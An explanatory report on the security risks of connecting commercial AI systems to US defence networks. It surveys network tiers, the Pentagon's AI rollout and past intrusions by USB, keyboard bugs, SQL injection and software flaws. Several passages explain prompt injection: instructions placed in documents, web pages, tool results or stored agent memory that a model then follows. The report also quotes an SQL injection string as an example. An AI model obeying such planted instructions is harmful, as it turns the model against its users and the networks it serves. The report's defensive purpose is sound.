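# Connecting AI systems to critical defence networks: security risks and the input channels attackers use

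## Defence networks, the AI systems on them and their input channels

Armed forces keep their information on separate computer networks, one for each classification level, and rely on that separation to keep outsiders from seeing plans, orders and intelligence. But people still need to put data into these networks, and an attacker can try every route they use. For decades, intruders have got in through USB sticks, emailed documents and web forms. Since December 2025, the US Department of Defense has given its staff commercial AI systems that read documents and web pages for them. An attacker who can influence what these systems read may have another way in.

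### The networks and their grades

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the Pentagon's worldwide data network and divides it by how sensitive the traffic is. DISA's *Network Services*, a catalogue archived in 2012, listed three main grades of data service. NIPRNet carries unclassified but sensitive traffic, SIPRNet carries secret traffic, and JWICS carries top-secret traffic, including intelligence that only people cleared for a particular compartment may see. The Defense Intelligence Agency administers JWICS, according to Fandom's military history wiki. Its users are mainly intelligence staff, and the rest of the military works mostly on the other two networks. Some projects, such as unannounced weapons, belong to special access programmes, which add further restrictions.

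All three networks use the same basic protocols as the public internet and offer familiar services such as email and web pages. They differ in who and what can reach them. In an older fact sheet, also titled *Network Services*, DISA described NIPRNet as a combat support network that includes internet access. A stranger can therefore email someone on NIPRNet, and that person can open a public web page.

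SIPRNet and JWICS have no such direct link to the internet, but neither has a perfect air gap, which would mean no network connection to less trusted networks. The Department of Defense's connection guide covers buffer zones where SIPRNet meets the networks of allies and other federal agencies. It also covers cross-domain solutions, which are approved devices that inspect and pass data between networks of different classification. People can link networks too. At one desk in the National Security Agency's operations centre in 2006, a single switch connected the same keyboard and screen to any of four physically separate networks, two unclassified, one secret and one top secret.

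Other governments divide their information in much the same way. Britain marks it Official, Secret or Top Secret and keeps separate defence networks for the higher grades. NATO has four classified grades, from NATO Restricted up to Cosmic Top Secret.

Cloud computing brought a second scale, the impact level (IL), which the Pentagon uses to grade how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. IL5 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government still has to protect, such as personnel files and technical drawings. IL6 covers secret data. The meaning of IL7 is less settled. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, while *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (DefenseScoop) describes it as the grade for top-secret and other highly sensitive data. A report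 that a product has IL7 approval may therefore not make clear which network and which data the approval covers.

Commanders depend on these networks in battle as well as in the office. Christopher Barnhurst, DISA's deputy director, said the agency "will not forget that the 'fight' is fought on SIPRNet" (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*). The Maven Smart System, Palantir's command software that combines intelligence and sensor data and helps staff choose targets, relies on classified networks. Even a weapon with no network connection in flight may depend on maps, coordinates and software updates prepared on a networked computer. Much supply and transport work passes through the unclassified tier, NIPRNet, so someone who altered fuel orders there could delay an operation without access to classified information.

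### Attack surface and input channels

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put data in or take data out. An input channel is any route by which a person, device or document feeds data to a computer. The attack surface is broader because it also includes the routes by which data leaves, such as outgoing email or a printer whose pages someone can carry away.

| Input channel | Examples | What the receiving system does | What an attacker tries |
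|---|---|---|---|
| Physical devices | USB drives, keyboards, maintenance laptops | Recognises the device and accepts its files or keystrokes | Gets someone to plug in a device that carries malicious software or types commands |
| Files and messages | Email, attachments, PDFs, images | Interprets the file and displays or runs its contents | Exploits a flaw in the program that opens the file, or deceives the recipient |
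| Form fields | Login pages, search boxes, web applications | Passes the typed text to a database or another program | Enters text that the other program treats as a command |
| Transfers between networks | Discs, cross-domain solutions, one-way links | Checks the data and copies it to the other network | Hides harmful content in data that will pass the checks |
| Text read by an AI system | Prompts, documents, web pages, results from other software | Feeds the text to the model together with the model's instructions | Places instructions in the text so that the model follows them |

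A single file can pass through several of these channels. A PDF may arrive by email on NIPRNet and cross to SIPRNet on a disc, where an AI system summarises it, and each step exposes a different program to the file. Text for an AI system is also harder to check than most other input. A form's designer can specify the format of a valid date or part number and reject everything else, but nobody can write such a rule for the ordinary prose that people want these systems to read.

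### Language models and agents

Most of the new AI systems on defence networks are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text in response to text. An LLM splits its input into short pieces called tokens, computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. Training sets the numbers used in that calculation, first with a vast body of writing and then with examples and ratings of good answers. This process does not guarantee that the output is true. Vincent (2026) describes the output as "convincing but not always correct" in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

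A language model does not firmly separate instructions from the material it is given. The operator's standing instructions, the user's question and any attached document reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each begins. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but this learned behaviour can fail because no fixed rule enforces it.

An AI agent is an LLM given tools and permissions so that it can take actions as well as answer. If a user asks an agent to reschedule a delivery, for example, the model writes a request in a fixed format, perhaps to look up the order. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to write its next request, perhaps to change the date. This repeats until the job is done or somebody stops it. The tools determine what kinds of action the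 agent can take, and the permissions determine whose records and accounts it can use them on.

Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes or files that the surrounding software feeds back to the model in later sessions. Memory saves users from having to explain their work again, but it also lets a hostile instruction, once saved, persist into later sessions. Tools expose the model in a different way, by fetching text that the user has never seen.

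### What the Pentagon has connected

Few defence staff had access to generative AI before 2025. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that roughly 80,000 people in the US Defense Department were using it at the start of the second Trump administration, and that much of it had been developed in military laboratories (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. DefenseScoop reported that, of the four, only Anthropic had its models in classified work at the time, through a partnership with Palantir.

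Mass adoption began on 9 December 2025 with GenAI.mil, a portal where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced it in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on the portal, and CDAO said that all the tools there were certified for CUI at IL5.

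CDAO also described two features that add text to the model's input. The first is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. The second is grounding in Google Search, which CDAO presented as a way to make the output reliable and reduce invented answers. It may well do so, but it also exposes a model that people use for CUI to text from the public web, which almost anyone can write.

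In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI at the classified tiers, IL6 and IL7 (*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*). The Pentagon gave no date for a working system, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts. By September at least some of the models were in use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that people working with Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT as well as xAI's Grok and liked them (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

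The list left out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Michael estimated that month that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models.

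ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, both at Impact Level 5 (IL5). Work on the military version of ChatGPT had begun in February, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers had to build an environment separate from the commercial service. A former defence official described the checks as "arduous", with the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) building the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out.

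The new products store material beyond a single conversation. The Department of War announced that ChatGPT Mil offers files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that a user has set up for a particular job). The Air Force's Personnel Center noted in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Grok for Government has persistent projects and "reusable playbooks". A security review therefore has to cover the stored files and instructions as well as what users type.

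GenAI.mil is used mostly for paperwork. The department lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses of ChatGPT Mil, and an OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logisticians might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requirements. Officials from both organisations said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. In June CDAO moved its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the platform (CDAO, 2026). The stated purposes on classified networks are closer to combat: combining data, improving commanders' understanding of a situation and helping them make decisions.

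At the conference Harper covered, Mazol said the department would extend frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes. In October the Pentagon launched a pilot that uses AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Classification determines which network a document belongs on, so an error or a successful manipulation could expose secrets to people and machines that should not have them.

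Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million users after two months, and the department counted 1.3 million in May and 1.6 million in June. On 22 September, Mazol gave a total of 1.7 million, out of a workforce of three million, and said that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. His total is hard to reconcile with the figure in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, which appeared two days later and also came from a senior official. The officials may have been counting different things, and the cumulative totals in the department's releases are the safer guide.

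The numbers for agents need more care. In April Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research directorate, said that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By May the department was claiming "hundreds of thousands". But in September another official, speaking anonymously, told Vincent that they could not build agents on government systems, use GenAI.mil in their inbox or connect other software to its models through an API.

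Access may vary between offices. Many of the agents in the official count are probably saved instructions with documents attached, which can read and write text but cannot act on other systems. The department gave no breakdown with its totals. Judging the risk requires knowing how many agents have permission to send, change or delete something.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in a strategy memo to senior leaders and commanders dated 9 January 2026, "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). In passages quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding systems with "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far a model does what the people responsible for it intend. In September,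 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, similarly rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

Officials also have more practical reasons for adopting AI. Glassman said in April that the department had lost some very good people to a resignation programme, and that the war with Iran had added to the workload of those who stayed. He said a short-handed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and judged the result its best in five years. Some outsiders also support the move onto classified networks. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop it was "long overdue" in such a paper-bound institution, but she wanted users trained against automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines.

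The evidence for large savings is still mostly anecdotal. The department says its staff have cut many tasks from months to days, but Glassman conceded that there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains. The anonymous official who complained to Vincent could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. That is a reason to move faster, but the official wanted agents, API access and a model in the inbox, each of which would give an attacker more to exploit. Some of the productivity the Pentagon wants comes from these connections.

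The argument that the United States must adopt AI quickly to keep up with rivals is persuasive if rivals would gain a real advantage by adopting it earlier. It doesn't help much in deciding on a particular connection, such as whether a model that reads outside email should also be able to send it. Connecting systems hastily can also help a rival, if the rival can steer one of them.

Hegseth has nonetheless aimed the policy at the approval process. According to Air University, the Air Force's centre for military education, he has said that the department now treats barriers to data sharing, testing and "authority to operate" (the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run) as operational risks. A special team can waive any requirement that is not in statute. An official who delays a connection because security evidence is missing may therefore have to show that the delay is more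 than bureaucratic.

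## Securing removable media, keyboards and other physical inputs

Some of the rules that slow down new connections to Pentagon networks date from 2008, when a worm on a USB stick got into classified systems. These rules matter for AI systems too, because people have to carry in the servers, maintenance laptops and often the software. Attackers have used physical devices against governments since at least the 1970s, and enough of these cases are public to judge which precautions work.

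### Why a computer accepts a new device

When someone plugs in a USB device, the device sends the computer a description of its maker, model and class, such as storage, keyboard or camera, and the operating system loads a matching driver. An ordinary computer doesn't verify the description, because the designers of USB wanted a new mouse to work at once, without an administrator's help. As a result, a device can identify itself as something it isn't. It can also report several classes at once, as a headset with volume buttons does, so an object that looks like a memory stick can act as a keyboard too.

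Genuine drives pose a different problem, because the computer may run a program from them without the user's knowledge. Older versions of Windows had a feature called autorun, meant for installation discs, that started a program as soon as someone inserted a drive. Microsoft switched it off for USB sticks in Windows 7, but attackers have also exploited the way Windows handles shortcuts, the small files behind desktop icons. Windows reads a shortcut to draw its icon, and some flaws let the attacker's program start as soon as a user opened the folder containing the shortcut. The security company ESET (2021) counted more than ten critical flaws in shortcut handling that Microsoft fixed in about a decade.

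### Agent.btz and Operation Buckshot Yankee

In 2008 someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm on the drive, agent.btz, copied itself onto a network of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, and spread through both unclassified and classified systems. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, made this public in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). He called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever and wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive.

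The Associated Press (2010) reported that the spy agency had inserted the drive as well, but Lynn does not say in his article who inserted it. At the Council on Foreign Relations that autumn, he said the intrusion happened with a thumb drive that was being used to transfer data from the unclassified to the classified networks. That sounds like an ordinary user doing routine work.

The worm needed little more than this habit to spread. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, describes it as a variant of SillyFDC, a three-year-old worm that copies itself from a drive to a computer and from there to the next drive. Once running, it could search the computer for data, open a backdoor and try to contact a server the attacker controlled. The security firm Symantec rated SillyFDC's risk as "very low" in 2007.

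Military users had been carrying data across in this way for years. In The Register's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (2026), Henkel, a former Air Force security worker, recalls pilots taking mission data on a CD to a classified system and then to the aircraft. They later switched to thumb drives, which staff in Afghanistan bought in local markets because that was easier than bringing in American equipment. According to the article, enemies of the United States noticed and began selling infected drives to local vendors. This account rests mainly on one person's memory, and nothing links agent.btz to a drive bought in a market. But it describes a way for an intelligence service to reach a classified network without having anyone on the base.

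The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were configured, and had no answer after more than a month. The department banned USB sticks and similar media in November 2008 and began to allow limited use again in February 2010. It also quickly rolled out new security software for individual computers and made security updates mandatory.

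Agent.btz also helped bring about US Cyber Command. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the military's scattered cyberdefence task forces to merge into one command, which began work in May 2010. Senior officers had been considering a merger before the worm appeared, so agent.btz probably sped up the change more than it caused it.

Some of the people who cleaned up the worm were reluctant to blame a foreign government. One officer told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but added, "But who knows?" The officer said months of forensic work had not made clear who was responsible. Shachtman asked why a spy service would launch such a feeble attack. Lynn repeated that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not discuss the evidence. He agreed that it was not the most capable threat, and argued that a compromise by something so simple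 showed the need for a new strategy.

Later findings tend to support Lynn but do not settle the matter. The Register cites a 2016 report in which the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed the malware to one or more Russian groups. Others have named Turla, a Russian espionage group, but ESET notes that some experts are not convinced.

The damage is also uncertain. Shachtman points out that SIPRNet and JWICS are barely connected to the internet, so a backdoor there might never have reached its owner. But ESET counts agent.btz among the malware that can carry data across an air gap on removable drives. Still, nobody has shown publicly that the attackers obtained any secrets. One officer in the operation was frightened by how fast the worm spread and how hard it was to respond, and both problems would have been just as bad if the infection had been an accident.

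### Malware built for air-gapped networks

ESET's review compared all 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs) then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. Every one used USB drives to get data across the gap.

Most of these frameworks work in much the same way. The attackers first infect an office computer that has internet access, often by email, and install a program that waits for someone to plug in a drive. The program adds malicious files to the drive. When the owner carries the drive to the isolated network, the malware runs there and copies documents it finds onto the drive. The office computer sends these copies to the attackers when the drive comes back. About half of the frameworks can only take data out, while the others can also carry commands in, which lets the attackers run programs on a computer they cannot contact directly. A few use no internet-connected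 computer and seem to depend on an accomplice with access to the building.

Academic researchers have demonstrated many subtler ways to get data out of an isolated computer, but ESET found no confirmed attack that used one. It therefore seems better to spend money on securing USB ports first. Some attacks may have gone undetected, however, because security companies discover much of their malware through reports that their products send over the internet, and isolated computers send none. The oldest known sample of the USBStealer framework dates from 2005, but the first public description came nine years later, as SecurityWeek noted.

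Stuxnet, the best-known framework, went beyond spying and damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz before researchers discovered it in 2010. It got in on USB drives through a flaw in Windows shortcuts that Microsoft had not yet fixed. It then searched for the Siemens software that controlled the centrifuges and changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Its makers could not rely on a live connection to the plant, so they had to program most of its decisions in advance. An air gap therefore does not prevent sabotage by an attacker who knows the target well enough.

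Governments have continued to face attacks of this type. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how GoldenJackal used a custom toolset against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. The group used another against a government organisation in an EU country several times between May 2022 and March 2024. SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* mentions small overlaps with Turla, but these are weak evidence of who is behind the group.

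In a case made public in June 2026, infected USB sticks spread malware inside a secure Japanese army network for nearly a year, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Nikkei and internal army documents. Nobody noticed until February 2025, when a soldier at Itami, near Osaka, complained of a slow computer. Investigators found the same malware, which had earlier links to a Chinese hacking group, on six of eight sticks. Users had plugged infected sticks into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements.

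Accounts differ on where the infected USB sticks came from. Nikkei reported that the army received them during earthquake relief work in March 2024. In September the army announced that a soldier had brought them in outside official procurement and that it could not trace their origin (三村, 2026, *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*). By then the government had announced a survey of USB use by local authorities nationwide (TechNews, 2026, *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本啟動全國自治體大調查*).

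### USB devices that pose as keyboards

In January 2022 the FBI warned about USB devices that, unlike the drives in these cases, only looked like storage drives. Its *FIN7 Cyber Actors Target US Businesses Through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* (2022) describes how a criminal group, FIN7, posted USB sticks to American companies. Some came with a letter containing COVID-19 guidance, supposedly from the health department, and others in a gift box with a forged thank-you note from Amazon. Transport and insurance companies were among the first targets in August 2021, and by November the group was sending parcels to the defence industry.

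When someone plugged in the stick, it registered as a keyboard and typed commands that made the computer download malware. The group then gained administrator rights and installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The FBI had already issued an alert about this method in March 2020, after the security firm Trustwave found one of the devices at a hospitality company, according to The Record.

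The device worked even on computers that blocked removable storage, because they recognised it as a keyboard. Antivirus software that scans drives would also have had no files to check until the download began. On an air-gapped network the download would fail, but the device could still type commands with the user's full permissions. If the user had an AI agent open, the device could also type instructions to the agent.

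### Project GUNMAN

An attacker can also tamper with a genuine keyboard. From about 1976 to 1984, the Soviet Union recorded what staff typed on electric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) recounts this history for the National Security Agency (NSA), which called its investigation Project GUNMAN.

The Americans learned in 1983 that an ally had found a bug in equipment at its own embassy. President Reagan approved a plan in February 1984 to replace equipment at the US embassy in Moscow. The NSA swapped about ten tons of it, told embassy staff that it was an upgrade, and took the old machines back to the United States to X-ray. On 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. X-rays of the whole machine revealed circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. The searchers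 eventually found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 from Moscow and three from Leningrad.

A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper. Six metal arms control the ball, and each character moves a different combination of them. Soviet technicians replaced the arms with ones that had magnets in their tips, and sensors in the bar detected which arms moved. The bug reduced each keystroke to a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes and sent them by radio in a short burst. Four bits allow only 16 values, so some characters must have shared a code. NSA analysts used the laws of probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text. The bug missed spaces and hyphens because they did not move the ball.

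American inspectors had missed earlier clues. In 1978 they found an antenna in the embassy's chimney and could not explain it. A technician examined typewriters that year but X-rayed only the motor and a few electrical parts, assuming a bug would draw its power there, but the bugs of the time ran on batteries. The Soviets could also turn the bugs off remotely when a search team was nearby, and they hid the signals among television broadcasts. Even in 1984, many NSA specialists expected to find the bug in encryption equipment. The bugged typewriters gave the Soviets the text before anyone had encrypted it, and a bugged keyboard today would capture a password or a question to an AI system in the same way.

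### Controls and their costs

A ban on removable media is the simplest precaution. If everyone had obeyed one in 2008, agent.btz would not have reached the classified networks on a thumb drive. A ban would also have stopped all 17 frameworks ESET studied from carrying data across an air gap, and it protects people from the USB sticks FIN7 sends by post. But it does not protect against a bugged keyboard, and it is hard on operators, who need to bring maps, updates and intelligence onto isolated networks. Without another way to do this, some will break the rule. Henkel, a 22-year-old of junior rank, told colonels and majors they were committing a violation, and nobody listened. The Pentagon itself relaxed its ban after 15 months. For a ban to last, operators need an approved alternative, such as a transfer gateway or a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction.

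A less drastic measure is an allow-list, which limits the computer to devices that an administrator has registered. It would have blocked a stick from a Kabul market or a Japanese soldier's pocket. If the list covers keyboards as well as drives, it should also block a device like FIN7's. But a malicious device can copy the description of an approved model. The FBI suggested setting an alert for the identifying numbers on FIN7's devices. This is worth doing, but an attacker can avoid the alert by changing the numbers. Drives that prove their identity cryptographically are harder to imitate.

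An allow-list also does little against malware that can spread on an approved drive, as agent.btz and most of the frameworks could. The main burden is record-keeping. Administrators have to register every drive and keyboard and be available when one breaks at night. An organisation that cannot count its computers, as Strategic Command could not in 2008, will struggle to keep such a list.

Disabling automatic execution creates very little work for operators, who only have to open files themselves. Shachtman names it as one of the simple ways to contain agent.btz. ESET (2021) also recommended blocking programs from running directly off a removable drive. This would stop a user from launching a fake installer, but it would create extra work for technicians who bring in real ones.

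Neither setting would have reliably stopped Stuxnet, which used a flaw in Windows, and neither affects a false keyboard. Security updates help with known flaws. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led ESET's research, said in Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* that many of the 17 frameworks used flaws that already had a fix. An isolated network easily falls behind on these fixes because someone has to carry them in.

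At a scanning station, a separate computer checks each drive before anyone uses it on the protected network. This would have had a fair chance of detecting agent.btz, a variant of a worm that security firms already knew. It could probably have caught the Japanese infection too, since a scan eventually identified the malware. The army already required scans on receipt and during use, but found that nobody had checked the memory device before use. Scanning delays every transfer, and people in a hurry will skip it if the computer accepts unscanned drives. Software that refuses any drive without a recent scan would prevent this.

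Scanners may not recognise custom tools such as GoldenJackal's. A stricter station copies only the files the user needs onto a clean drive. This leaves behind anything hidden elsewhere on the original, though a harmful document could still get through. The station is exposed to every suspect device people bring to it, including ones that pose as keyboards, so it should have no connection to the protected network, and staff should be able to wipe and rebuild it quickly.

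ESET calls removing or disabling the USB ports on every air-gapped computer the "ultimate protection", and on those computers it would have stopped agent.btz, the frameworks and FIN7's devices. Few organisations can go that far, because keyboards and mice usually need USB too. An attacker in the room can unplug a keyboard and use its port, so a more practical version fixes the keyboard's cable in place, blocks the spare ports with physical locks and leaves working ones only on the few machines that import data. Operators then have to walk to those machines and perhaps queue. The import machines become the obvious target, but a security team can monitor a few machines more closely than it could monitor every computer.

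Of these controls, only inspecting the equipment would have found the GUNMAN bugs, and it is also the most expensive. About 25 people worked six days a week on the search and used more than 10,000 sheets of X-ray film, when the manufacturer made only about 3,000 a year. The NSA could buy only 50 of the 250 replacement typewriters the embassy needed, so it gave them to the most sensitive offices. Inspectors also need to know what a normal machine looks like inside. The NSA had taken apart and X-rayed the new equipment before shipping it to give later inspectors a reference for comparison. The technician in 1978 may well have lacked one.

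Preventing tampering takes less effort than finding it afterwards. The Soviets most likely installed the bugs while their customs officials had the typewriters, and a skilled technician needed only about half an hour for each. The NSA protected the replacements with couriers, bags that the Soviets could not copy and staples with microscopic markings. The Soviet Union forbade staff at its own embassies to use electric typewriters for classified work and sent them manual ones by diplomatic pouch. Seals only help if the people who receive the equipment understand them. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited the USS Mount Whitney and found that the man in charge of its encryption keys had removed them all from their tamper-proof canister.

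AI servers for a classified network contain far more parts than a typewriter, and few organisations could X-ray and compare every board. But organisations can control who handles the machines between the factory and the server room, and keep records of where each one went. The State Department destroyed such records every two years. The FBI was therefore unable to find out who had used the 16 typewriters, and so what the Soviets might have read.

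## Securing files, messages and form fields

An attacker who cannot get near the equipment can still send data to it, because websites accept form entries from anyone and mail servers accept messages from strangers. Many intrusions through these channels happen because a program treats outside data as instructions. In others, the program works correctly but a person believes a false message.

### SQL injection and parameterised queries

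Many websites keep their records in a database and fetch them with commands in a language called SQL. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, uses the example of a page that looks up a customer's account balance. In a badly written version, the program builds the SQL command by joining its own text to whatever the visitor types. If the visitor types "tom", the database receives this:

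```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name starts and stops. A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` changes the command:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the condition. Since 1 always equals 1, every customer meets the condition, and the database returns all the balances.

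A parameterised query prevents this by fixing the structure of the command before the data arrives. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The database interprets the command before the program supplies the name, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name. It searches for a customer called `tom' or '1'='1` and finds no match. This remedy does not work against prompt injection, because a language model has no placeholder that can hold only data.

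A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so developers who need to vary those names should choose them from a fixed list. A parameterised query also does not check whether the visitor is allowed to see the record. Someone who changes a customer number in a web request may produce a valid query for another person's account. OWASP therefore also recommends least privilege. For example, a login page should use a database account that can read usernames and passwords but cannot change anything.

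The popular database MySQL has offered this protection since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. They issued it after attackers used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations. The agencies warn against relying on code that tries to remove dangerous characters from the input, which they call brittle and often easy to bypass. SQL injection still rose from third place to second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Since the remedy is cheap and well known, a buyer can reasonably ask a supplier to show that someone has checked all the code for this flaw.

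### Attacks on military websites

In January 2009, visitors to the website of the Army's McAlester Ammunition Plant in Oklahoma were sent to a page protesting against climate change. McDougall's *Anti-U.S. Hackers Infiltrate Army Servers* (2009) reported that a group in Turkey called m0sted had broken into the plant's web server and another at the Army Corps of Engineers' Transatlantic Center in Virginia. SC Media's *Hackers hit U.S. Army websites* reports that the group used SQL injection. iTnews' *Hackers hit US Army websites* dates the attack on the Corps of Engineers to September 2007.

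Other military sites had the same weakness. Also in January 2009, attackers used SQL injection to deface the website of the headquarters that handles military incident response around Washington, according to a researcher quoted by CGISecurity (2009). A year later, a Romanian hacker demonstrated a vulnerability in an Army housing site, which also stored passwords in plain text, according to Dark Reading's *U.S. Army Website Hacked* (2010).

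The flaw that lets attackers deface a web page can also do more serious harm by exposing sensitive records. US Justice Department prosecutors allege in an indictment that hackers used SQL injection against two Army commands in October 2012, taking personal data on more than 1,000 people from the Network Enterprise Technology Command and confidential contract bids from the Army Contracting Command. They also allege that the hackers got personal data on more than 4,000 people from the Missile Defense Agency through ColdFusion, a product for building web applications.

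Attackers can also use a public website to get into the network behind it. In 2013 Iranian hackers got into the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, the Navy's largest unclassified network, through a security gap in a public-facing site, according to International Business Times' *US Navy Needed Four Months And $10 Million To Clear Iranian Hackers*. Gallagher (2014) reports that a flaw in the network where the Navy hosted the web server then let them go deeper. Gallagher dates the attack to August 2012, but 2013 is more likely, because in September 2013 officials told the Associated Press (2013) that it had happened about two weeks earlier.

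Those officials described a low-level intrusion. By February 2014 another official was calling it "a real big deal", according to The Washington Times (2014), which reported that the network had 800,000 users in 2,500 locations. The Navy needed about four months to remove the intruders. FCW's *Revisiting the Navy’s blueprint for cyber operations* (2015) says that they took diagrams of the web portals between the network's unclassified and classified sections, although a senior defence official had told the Wall Street Journal that they stole no data. If they did take the diagrams, breaking into an unclassified network gave them information they could use to attack a classified one.

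The method was "relatively unsophisticated", according to the Journal's reporting. Fixing the website would have stopped it, and a firm barrier between the web server and the internal network might have too. The barrier is the better investment, since nobody can promise that a public website has no flaws. Vice Admiral Jan Tighe, who later ran the Navy's cyber command, judged success in a similar way, telling reporters that no adversary had carried out a successful operation since the clean-up. Breaking Defense noted that this did not rule out initial break-ins.

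### Log4Shell and the SharePoint attacks

Some of the most damaging flaws are in components that thousands of organisations share. Log4j 2 is a free component that many Java programs use to log events. Log entries often contain text from outside, such as the username from a failed login. Log4j searched this text for special expressions and replaced them with information it looked up. One kind of expression could make it load code from another server. An attacker could therefore run a program on a server just by sending text that the server would log. This flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public in late 2021.

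Iranian government hackers used it against a civilian federal agency that had not updated a server running VMware Horizon, which gives staff remote access to their desktops. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) reports that they then installed software that mines cryptocurrency, moved to the domain controller (the server that manages logins for the whole network) and collected credentials. CISA investigated in June and July 2022, but Government Technology's *CISA ALERT* says the intruders may have been inside since February.

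Updates could not have prevented the first attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, because the attackers used a zero-day, a flaw that had no fix yet. In July 2025 they broke into servers around the world and left a backdoor that let them read everything on the server and run their own code without a password, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). They also tried to steal the cryptographic keys that a server uses to check that data came from itself. Someone with these keys can forge such data and get back in after an update, so administrators have to replace the keys as well as install the update.

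The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. An Energy Department spokesman confirmed the breach, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers. ProPublica names the Department of Homeland Security as another victim, and the security firm Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised servers at over 148 organisations. Anonymous sources cited by CPO Magazine said the nuclear agency had lost no classified information.

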